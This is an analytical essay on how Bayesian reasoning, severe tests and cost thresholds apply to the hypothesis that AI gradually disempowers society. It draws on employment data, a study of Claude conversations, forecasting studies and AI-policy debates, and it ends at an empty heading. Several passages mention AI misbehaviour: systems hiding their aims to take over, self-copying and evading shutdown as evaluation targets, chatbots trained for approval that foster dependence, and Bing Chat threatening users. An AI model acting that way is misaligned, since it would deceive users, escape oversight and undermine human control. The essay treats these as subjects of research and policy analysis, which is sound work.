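Disagreements about causes are a serious problem for Bayesians because they affect the likelihoods as well as the priors. Suppose Maria and Tom both start with a credence of 10% in S, compared with O alone. Maria gives a fall in trust a probability of 0.6 under S and 0.5 under O. Tom thinks AI would make public services work better for years before anything went wrong, so he gives it 0.5 under S and 0.6 under O. After ten independent surveys that all show a fall, Maria is at 41% and Tom is below 2%, although both followed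 the same updating rule. Theorems showing that evidence eventually overwhelms different priors do not apply here, because they assume that people agree on the likelihoods.

### Evidence everyone already had

A prior is supposed to come before the evidence, but much of the evidence for S, such as lobbying and the oil states, is older than S. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this creates a problem for Bayesians. If a person is already certain of E, then P(E) = 1 and P(E | S) = 1, so Bayes' theorem gives:

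P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E) = P(S)

Strictly, then, old evidence can never support a new theory. Yet physicists counted Mercury's orbit in Einstein's favour.

One answer is to ask how probable E would have seemed to someone who did not know it. Dorling had to do this for the moon, and Mayo doubted that anyone could say what odds an astronomer would have offered on an effect before its discovery. The estimate is no easier for S, because someone who had never heard of lobbying would understand politics so differently that her opinion of AI would be of little use.

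Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* builds on work by Daniel Garber and treats the problem as one of new explanations of common knowledge. On this view, physicists in 1915 already knew about Mercury's orbit, and their credence in Einstein's theory rose when they learned that the theory explained it.

A reader of Kulveit and colleagues might likewise have known that many oil states neglect their citizens without noticing that dependence on labour could explain it. If she thinks her probability of finding such an explanation was 0.8 under S and 0.5 under O, her credence in S should rise from 10% to 15%. If she thinks Kulveit and colleagues shaped their argument to fit the oil states, the ratio of those probabilities should be much closer to 1, because the argument would then have fitted whether or not S was true.

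Ordinary causes explain lobbying and falling trust about as well as S does, so it makes little difference here which answer a Bayesian prefers. A more common mistake is to count this evidence twice. If a reader settled on a prior of 10% partly because she knew how companies influence governments, she shouldn't raise it when an article reminds her of the tobacco industry.

Believers in sudden takeover face the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution "trained" people to pass on their genes and that people then invented birth control. People knew about birth control before anyone worried about AI training, so it can support the theory only as a known fact that the theory newly explains.

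### Ranges instead of single numbers

A reader who can't justify a prior of exactly 10% may prefer an imprecise credence, a range such as 2% to 30%. She applies Bayes' theorem to every number in the range. The range is a more honest report of what she knows, and it lets other people see how much of her conclusion comes from the prior.

It can also make her estimate less definite as she learns more, just as the two readers who started at 2% and 30% moved further apart. After the same ten successful predictions, her range would be 11% to 73%.

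More strangely, if the likelihoods are imprecise too, she can know in advance that reading the survey will make her credence less precise, whatever it shows. Suppose she begins at exactly 10%, but after hearing Maria and Tom argue she can say only that the probability of a fall in trust is between 0.4 and 0.6 under S. Under O it is 0.5. If trust falls, the likelihood ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, and her credence widens to a range of 8.2% to 11.8%. If trust does not fall, the ratio has the same limits, so her credence widens to the same range. Philosophers call this dilation, and they disagree about whether it is absurd or a fair description of someone who does not know what the survey means.

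A very wide range of credences keeps a person from ever being wrong, much as vague wording protects a hypothesis from refutation. Someone who claims to know nothing about S could include every credence between 0 and 1. Her range would still run from 0 to 1 after ten thousand successful predictions, because for any amount of evidence, some priors are low enough to leave her doubtful and others are high enough to leave her nearly sure. To learn anything from a survey, she would first have to rule out some of those priors, and Bayes' theorem does not supply the reasons for doing so.

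## Which observations could separate slow failure from ordinary trouble

Someone who cannot defend a prior can still look for better evidence. Surveys that find a fall in trust shift credence very little, because such a fall is almost as likely under the ordinary-trouble hypothesis (O) as under the slow-failure hypothesis (S), and just as likely under the correctable-harm hypothesis (M) as under S. One observation that was likely under S and very unlikely under its rivals would shift credence as much as hundreds of these surveys.

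### What makes a test severe

Better evidence comes from what Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. Coston explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) that a severe test of a claim would very probably expose a flaw if the claim had one. A driving test in an empty car park isn't severe, because most bad drivers would pass it.

Checking for an early sign of S is a test of this kind. Suppose S is false because O is true. If trust has a 0.5 probability of falling under O, a survey has only an even chance of revealing the error. Requiring ten independent surveys to all show a fall would be a much harder test, since under O that would happen about once in a thousand tries, although S would usually fail it too. But if S is false because M is true, no number of surveys would reveal the error. Because a test can be severe against one rival and useless against another,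 anyone who calls a test of S severe should name the rival.

Coston also describes negative controls, in which researchers look for an effect where it should not exist. Drug trials do this with placebos. Economists studying a new law check whether its supposed effects appeared before it passed, in which case something else probably caused them. A researcher who blames AI for the growing influence of large companies over regulators could check whether that influence grew as fast before 2022, or in industries that barely use AI.

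### How climate scientists told two kinds of warming apart

In the 1990s, people argued about whether the lower atmosphere was warming. Ground thermometers showed a clear rise, but the satellite record compiled by John Christy and Roy Spencer showed hardly any. Even people who accepted the warming could blame the sun, since a brighter sun and extra carbon dioxide would both heat the Earth's surface.

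A brighter sun should warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. More carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, because it traps heat below and lets the air above radiate more heat into space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this cooling in 1967, well before records were good enough to check it. By 1996, Benjamin Santer and colleagues could show that the observed pattern resembled the one that models predicted from human emissions. Researchers didn't find the main remaining error in the satellite record until 2005.

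Even this test needed an auxiliary hypothesis. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, especially its lower part, so some of the cooling would have happened without extra carbon dioxide. Scientists therefore modelled the ozone loss separately and looked higher up, where carbon dioxide has a stronger effect.

The precedent is encouraging for testing O, because people could check whether the trouble is concentrated where AI would cause it even if they never agree on whether society is getting worse overall. The precedent is less useful for telling S from M. AI causes the early damage under both hypotheses, so evidence that separates them has to come from attempts to undo that damage.

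The sudden takeover hypothesis is harder to test this way because its defenders expect a capable system to hide its aims. Companies and governments that hand their work to AI, by contrast, leave evidence in payrolls, budgets and court cases.

### Three patterns worth looking for

The table gives three patterns that could separate the hypotheses. Nobody on any side has published such a list, so the entries are inferences from the mechanisms each side describes.

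| What to measure | If S is true | If O is true | If M is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long repairs to AI failures last | They last at first, then fail sooner as AI takes over the checking. | About as long as repairs to other software. | As long as before, or longer. |
| How closely policy follows public opinion when a state depends less on taxing wages | Less closely, and the change persists. | It depends on wealth, parties and polarisation, with little link to AI. | Less closely at first, until voters or courts force a change. |
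| What it costs to give work back to people | It keeps rising, fastest where AI does the most. | It stays close to the cost of replacing any other system. | It rises, then levels off as organisations train people and keep backups. |

The most distinctive prediction of S is that corrections will work and then stop working. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly refuses claims. An investigator could record how many months pass between each repair and the return of the same fault. Shorter gaps would not be enough to support S, because the agency may be updating its software more often, so she should compare them with the gaps in non-AI software that changes as quickly.

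Public databases of AI incidents collect failures mainly from news reports, which rarely follow up on whether a repair lasted. The closest thing to a figure comes from a simulation in Sahoo (2026), *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In the model, institutions spend their money and staff on visible crises and gradually lose the ability to question decisions made by AI. They pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and some money is reserved for less visible problems. This fits S, which predicts that repairs gain time but don't change the outcome. But a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, and defenders of M reject Sahoo's assumption that institutions would have no incentive to rebuild what they had lost.

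There is more evidence about governments and revenue, most of it from oil states. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo ran a more severe test by following individual countries over many decades, which controls for lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Saudi Arabia. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments seized the oil companies and kept the profits that had previously gone abroad.

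If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on whether the state itself collects the money. Kulveit and colleagues can then make a more specific prediction, that governments that tax AI profits heavily should become less responsive to their citizens, while governments of countries where AI profits go to foreign companies should not, or at least not for this reason. O and M give no particular reason to expect that difference.

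It is also uncertain how much influence ordinary Americans had before AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of the well-off and of interest groups, they found that average citizens' opinions had almost no effect on what the government did. Critics answered that average and well-off Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page were right, ordinary Americans had little influence to lose, and a low score in 2035 would be poor evidence that AI had taken it from them.

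The best evidence on whether reversing delegation does harm comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If AI did cause it, a clinic that switched the system off would provide worse care than it did before introducing it.

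That favours S and M over O, but only slightly, because people lose skills whenever a machine takes over a task. *Who's in Charge?* points out that someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not necessarily lost any power. Returning to the same clinics later would be a better test of S against M. Under M, managers would notice the problem and have doctors practise without AI, and the detection rate would recover. Under S, competition for patients and money would leave no time for practice.

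Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that working without AI will become harder. If firms and workers believe that AI will soon take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it, so the skills begin to disappear before AI can fully replace them. A government could measure this with yearly drills in which a tax office or a hospital runs part of its work without AI for a week and publishes the delays, errors and extra cost.

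### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of GDP looks like a good test because Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall towards zero. They cite a steady American share of about 60%, a pattern that the economist Nicholas Kaldor had made famous by 1961. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

This only appears to confirm S. The two figures measure different things: the Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, while Kulveit and colleagues' figure covers the whole economy. The Bureau's series also fails a negative control, because most of its fall, from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, had happened six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

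Economists have several explanations for the earlier decline:

- **Dominant firms.** David Autor and colleagues argued that sales have shifted towards very large, profitable companies that spend a smaller part of their revenue on wages.
- **Cheaper machines.** Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued that falling prices for computers and equipment led firms to replace workers with capital.
- **Weaker workers.** Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers blamed the decline of unions and of workers' bargaining power.
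- **Accounting.** Dongya Koh and colleagues traced much of the fall to a change in how statisticians count spending on software and research.

Any of these could still be at work, so the 2025 figure barely favours S over O. Breaking the figure down could be more useful. If dominant firms are responsible, the share should fall mainly because sales move from one company to another. If AI is replacing workers, the share should also fall within the companies that adopt it, and most in the jobs where AI does the work unaided. This pattern would be the economic equivalent of the cooling stratosphere, but it would only distinguish O from S and M, not S from M.

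Tracking consumer spending would also help with that. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that it makes up around 70% of American GDP. If labour's share of income collapsed but households still did most of the spending, because they owned stocks or received public payments, the economy would still depend on what people wanted to buy. That would favour M over S. If household spending's share fell too, people would be losing influence as customers as well as workers. But a society could keep both shares high and still lose control in the way Christiano described, with prosperous people making choices that AI advisers had arranged for them.

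### Are young workers the first sign?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for AI's effect on jobs using records from ADP, an American payroll company. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared workers of different ages in each group.

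Total employment in the sample grew by 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Employers were hiring fewer young people rather than firing them faster.

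The study has several features of a severe test. Older workers in the same occupations serve as a negative control, since a slump in banking, for example, should hurt them too, and they show no comparable gap. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is absent where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed that figure little, as did excluding computing jobs.

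Other results count against an AI explanation. The gap falls from 18 points to 9 after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It falls to 8, with a margin of error that includes zero, after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education may be part of how AI has its effect, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge schools teach. If so, adjusting for education removes some of the effect being measured. But the pandemic may also have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would be an ordinary cause.

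The timing is ambiguous too. Exposed jobs boomed for young people early in the pandemic and had begun to lose ground before ChatGPT was released. The relative position of these jobs fell by about 30 points from its 2020 peak. A return to normal would explain roughly 13 of those points, which only undid the boom, but not the other 17, which took exposed jobs below where they had been in 2018 and 2019.

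The pattern is much weaker in national data, and this is the hardest result to explain away. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, again with a margin of error that includes zero. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues attributed the difference between the two datasets mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They called their findings descriptive and did not claim to show that AI was the cause.

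The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar pattern in France. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations whose work AI can most easily do or assist with. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reported a scope of more than 1,500 occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people also left their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms.

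Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) noted that the jobs people can most easily do from home are also the easiest to automate, which complicates the explanation of a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs. Employers may avoid hiring beginners for remote work because beginners are hard to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work explained little of the American gap, but Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained a good deal.

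Canadian evidence is more favourable to O. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not AI could do the work. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent changes came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade disputes with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported a similar conclusion from a later Statistics Canada study. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but it dated the start of this change to 2019.

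The DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It added that some companies blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

Suppose a reader thinks the American and French results are 2.5 times as probable under S or M, in which AI is reducing junior hiring, as under O. If she starts with 10% for S, 30% for M and 60% for O, she should move to about 16%, 47% and 37%. If she then thinks the Canadian results are only 0.7 times as probable under S or M as under O, S falls to 13% and O rises to 46%. She may prefer other ratios, but M will always gain three times as many percentage points as S. The youth-employment studies are among the best evidence against O, but they provide almost no evidence for S over M.

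Later data could help distinguish M from S. If M is true, new kinds of junior work, training schemes or union agreements should narrow the gap, whereas if S is true, the gap should persist and move up to more experienced workers. But people who were 22 to 25 in 2026 will be 26 to 29 in 2030, so a generation that employers never hired will be missing from the older age group even if AI never learns to do that group's work. A fall in hiring of people who already had ten years' experience would be better evidence that the problem was spreading.

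### What people ask Claude to decide

Losing the ability to judge for oneself is different from losing a job. *Who's in Charge?* looked for evidence of this loss of judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of its four authors also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment". The team searched for signs of situational disempowerment, including people letting Claude make personal decisions for them, using software that classifies and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read them.

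The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Risky conversations were more common when people asked about relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. A few, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted it.

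Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and who sends ratings may have changed over that period. The researchers could not identify the cause.

These figures are weak evidence against O. People have long asked friends, priests and astrologers what to do, and the study had no comparison group to show whether Claude gives worse advice or makes people more dependent than those advisers do. It also measured the potential for harm in single conversations, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next.

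Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots, so a company that trained for approval could make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores improved. This is a small, measurable example of Christiano's worry about proxies. The study also found that a model Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

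M predicts that companies can fix this once they know about it. Anthropic could train Claude against these patterns and have outsiders repeat the measurement every year, including for kinds of conversation the training didn't cover. If the rate fell and stayed low for five years while people used Claude for more and more decisions, M would pass a fairly severe test. If the rate fell in the conversations Anthropic measured but rose in others, the result would look much more like S.

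### Asking forecasters which questions matter

Another way to find good evidence is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. For several weeks in 2023, it brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

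The participants looked for questions that reality would answer by 2030 and that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best asked whether independent evaluators would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. (This doesn't contradict the rule that nobody can expect her own credence to move in a particular direction, because each group expected the answer to move the other one.)

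McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to produce better questions in the institute's second study, *Conditional Trees* (2024). They asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would most change their view of AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecast of human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions due to be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. That figure is rough because only eight people judged the questions, and even the more informative questions may change forecasts only slightly.

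The study's measure accounts for both how likely an event is and how much it would change someone's mind. Suppose a reader has 10% credence in S, and a dramatic event would raise it to 50%. If the event has only a 2% chance of happening, her credence will move by 1.6 percentage points on average. A single survey of trust would move it by 1.8 points on average. A good question for testing S therefore needs an answer that is both uncertain and informative.

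Both studies mainly covered catastrophe or extinction by 2100, so their results are more relevant to sudden takeover than to slow failure. One question in the first study, about the next thousand years, came closer to slow failure. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. The groups disagreed far more about this century than about the long run. But a comfortable society in which people had no say would not count as any of those outcomes, so we don't know how the participants would have judged S.

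Later work by the institute shows why a forecaster's track record may not resolve the disagreement either. In 2025 it checked predictions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Yet the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy about near-term events and their level of worry about extinction. Nobody has yet run such an exercise for slow failure, with believers in S and M choosing the questions together.

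### Saying in advance what would count

A good question helps little if people decide what the answer means only after seeing it. AI companies face this problem when they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. (McCaslin also led the conditional-trees study.) Its criteria include whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would have falsified its conclusions, and whether the evaluators registered those conditions beforehand.

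For example, a company might state before testing that it will treat a model as dangerous if the model matches experienced virologists on a set of laboratory problems. If it does, the company can't then call the problems too easy without everyone seeing that it has changed its mind. STREAM also recommends predicting how models will perform in the near future and describing any notable disagreement over what the results mean.

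The standard covers dangerous capabilities, which matter more for misuse and sudden takeover than for slow failure, but people who argue about S could use the same rule. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | What would count heavily against it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| S | Organisations that have handed most of their decisions to AI can return them to people as cheaply, relative to their budgets, as in 2027. | 2040 |
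| O | In at least five countries, national surveys show a gap of 15% or more for young workers in exposed jobs, after allowing for education. | 2030 |
| M | Fewer than half of the harms that courts or official inquiries blame on AI are put right within ten years, and the proportion is falling. | 2045 |

Each side should also write down how likely it thinks each result is under its own hypothesis and under its rivals. Otherwise a believer in S could agree to the test in the first row, then say in 2040 that she had always expected reversal to stay easy for a while.

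Committing to a test in advance doesn't make it a good test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Outsiders also have to check the results. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a reliable estimate, and a single person coded them.

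If researchers publish a test of S, a government or company that knows the measure can improve its score without giving people any more control. STREAM suggests a partial solution in its advice on sensitive information, which lets a company leave dangerous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body that then publishes a statement about them. Researchers could likewise publish the general question and the deadline but leave the exact list of decisions, offices and countries with an independent body until the results are in.

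## How much evidence is needed before acting

The tests proposed above have deadlines between 2030 and 2045, and governments will make many decisions about AI before then. People often confuse three questions about the slow-failure hypothesis (S): whether it is scientific, how probable it is, and whether to act on it. Popper's criterion addresses only whether S is scientific, and likelihood ratios help with how probable it is. Whether to act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is why people who think a house fire very unlikely still buy insurance.

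A critic who says that governments can ignore a slow AI failure hypothesis because it is unfalsifiable has not considered how probable it is. It is also a mistake to treat the hypothesis as likely because the loss would be terrible, since the size of a loss is not evidence that it will happen. Both mistakes are just as common in arguments about sudden takeover.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

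Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make moral judgements as part of their work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". The claim that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison should require much more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even considered how sure they needed to be.

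Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. She can't tell from the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to monkeys. The probability that it is safe could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. If she uses the doctor's standard for both, the vet will throw away useful vaccine. So she should report the probability and let each of them decide.

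Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so she must still make a moral judgement. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks list laws without probabilities, and that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. Disagreements about priors show that this is still a problem.

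Jeffrey's view suits slow failure better, because S bears on many decisions. A hospital might be deciding whether doctors should practise without AI, while a parliament considers a ban on AI in government. The two could agree on the probability of S and still reasonably act differently. Asking whether they "accept" S would obscure this.

Rudner's point is harder to avoid when scientists give advice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) agreed with critics of Rudner's original argument but maintained that, for practical reasons, advisers to policymakers must make value judgements. An adviser whose credence in S ranges from 2% to 30% must choose whether to call it "unlikely" or "a serious possibility" in a one-page briefing, and a minister might act on only one of those phrases.

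### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose that losing control would cost society 100 units, and that a measure costing 1 unit would halve the chance of it. The measure might be to keep enough trained staff to run tax offices and hospitals without AI. If p is the credence in S, the expected benefit is 0.5 × p × 100, or 50p, which exceeds the cost when p is above 2%. In general, a measure pays when:

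p > cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

The survey showing a fall in trust has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of S over the ordinary-trouble hypothesis (O). For a reader with a 1.8% credence in S, the survey raises that credence to about 2.2%. This changes the decision, because the measure's expected benefit rises from 0.9 units to nearly 1.1, above its cost of 1 unit. A reader who starts at 10% moves to 11.8%, but already supported the measure because its expected benefit was five times its cost. If trust had held up, this reader's credence would have dropped to 8.2%, and they would still have supported the measure.

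Even to the first reader, the survey is worth no more than 0.04 units. It has about an even chance of showing a fall, and if it does, the measure will bring her a net gain of only 0.08 units. Weak evidence changes decisions only near the threshold, where a wrong choice also loses the least.

Different measures have different thresholds. These figures are only illustrative:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Pays when credence in S exceeds |
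|---|---|---|---|
| Record which public decisions AI makes | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |
| Keep staff who can work without AI | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Bar AI from most government decisions | 20 | 80% | 25% |

A reader who gives S a 10% probability should support either of the first two measures and oppose the third, the ban. If she also thinks the correctable-harm hypothesis (M) is three times as probable as S, early signs such as falling trust cannot raise S above 25%, so they cannot justify the ban. If the government already keeps the trained staff, the ban's threshold rises to 50% because only half the risk is left for it to reduce.

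M can also lower a threshold, because trained staff would be useful during the temporary damage that M predicts as well. If they would save 2 units in that case, and the reader's credence in M is 30%, the expected benefit offsets 0.6 units of the cost. The measure is then worth taking if her credence in S is above 0.8%.

Setting the loss at 100 units is a moral judgement, as Rudner would have pointed out. Someone who would hardly mind living comfortably without any say in how society is run might put the loss at 10 units, which would raise the threshold for keeping trained staff to 20%. Almost anyone would consider extinction in a sudden takeover a greater loss, so the same argument gives lower thresholds for precautions against it, although keeping trained tax officials would offer little protection.

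### When waiting is worthwhile

A reader may agree that a measure is worth its cost and still prefer to wait for better evidence. Suppose her credence in S is 10% and the measure costs 4 units instead of 1. If she acts now, she gains 5 − 4 = 1 unit on average. Suppose also that a decisive test in ten years will show whether S is true. If the measure would work just as well then, she could wait and take it only if S is true, for an average gain of 0.1 × (50 − 4) = 4.6 units. If there is a chance q that the measure will no longer work by then, waiting gains 4.6 × (1 − q) units on average, which is better than acting now unless q is above about 78%.

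If the survey replaces the decisive test, waiting has no advantage. After the survey, her credence would be 11.8% or 8.2%, and the measure would be worth taking at either level. Because neither result would change her decision, any chance of losing the opportunity to act makes waiting worse than acting now. Delay is worthwhile only if evidence that could change the decision will arrive while correction is still possible.

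Slow failure meets this condition only in part. Employment data are already providing evidence on whether AI is causing the early problems, which helps distinguish S from O. It could make sense to wait a few years for more evidence before taking an expensive measure that would be useless if O were true. Evidence to distinguish S from M will probably come later. The clearest sign of S would be that corrections have stopped working, and by then it may be too late to make them. The cost of giving work back to people is a more useful sign, because under S it should rise well before reversal becomes impossible.

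Waiting for enough surveys to distinguish S from O could take too long. Even at ten independent surveys a year, it would take about 22 years, and institutions in Sahoo's simulation can pass the point of no return before then. The simulation illustrates the risk of waiting but isn't a forecast.

Gathering the evidence may also do harm, as Kovarik and colleagues warned about research on extinction from AI. In the case of slow failure, people can learn how a half-automated state treats its citizens only if some state automates half its work.

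The case for waiting is even weaker for sudden takeover, if a capable AI system would hide its aims until nobody could stop it. But early action can be hard to reverse too. A costly licensing law could protect the largest AI companies from competition and increase their influence over the regulator, which is one of the early signs of S. Giving the law an expiry date would make such a mistake easier to correct.

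### The evidence dilemma

For many AI risks, governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its writing group included Kapoor, Kasirzadeh and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment".

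Bengio and colleagues devote most of their chapter on loss of control to what they call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. Passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily for important decisions, is closer to S. They cover similar scenarios briefly in a section on human autonomy. They call it highly speculative that small losses of autonomy could add up across economic and political systems, and note that researchers lack empirical methods for detecting or measuring such an effect. Until such methods exist, a government that waits for evidence of slow failure may see none even if it is happening.

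Some people want a high standard of evidence before governments act. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, he said that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, wanted lawmakers to first understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

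The best argument for this position is that early rules can go out of date. Some governments decided which AI models to regulate by how much computing power developers had used to train them. Developers then found they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power each time someone used it, so training computing power became a poorer guide to what a model could do.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Researchers can study some harms more easily than others, and an unprecedented danger can exist despite a good record. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft published no report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023.

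All of this applies to slow failure, since influence is hard to measure, no society has lost it to machines, and companies hold much of the relevant data. This explains why evidence might be missing, but it isn't evidence for S. The comparison with tobacco that Casper and colleagues make is weaker. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The doctor was ignoring strong evidence, whereas nobody has comparable evidence for S over M.

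Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

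Process rules need little evidence to justify them because they cost little, and what governments learn from them can improve later decisions. Opponents can fairly answer that 15 sets of paperwork cost more than one, and that governments may use the information to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do some of the most burdensome things on the list. They add that if new information persuades lawmakers to go further, that will be evidence-based policy.

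The list is also weak on slow failure, because nearly all its goals concern the companies that develop AI, whereas much of the evidence about S would come from the banks, hospitals and welfare offices that use it. A process rule designed for S would require large organisations to record which decisions they leave to AI, how often people overturn those decisions, and what it costs to work without AI for a week. The omission is a little surprising, since David Krueger also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

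### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

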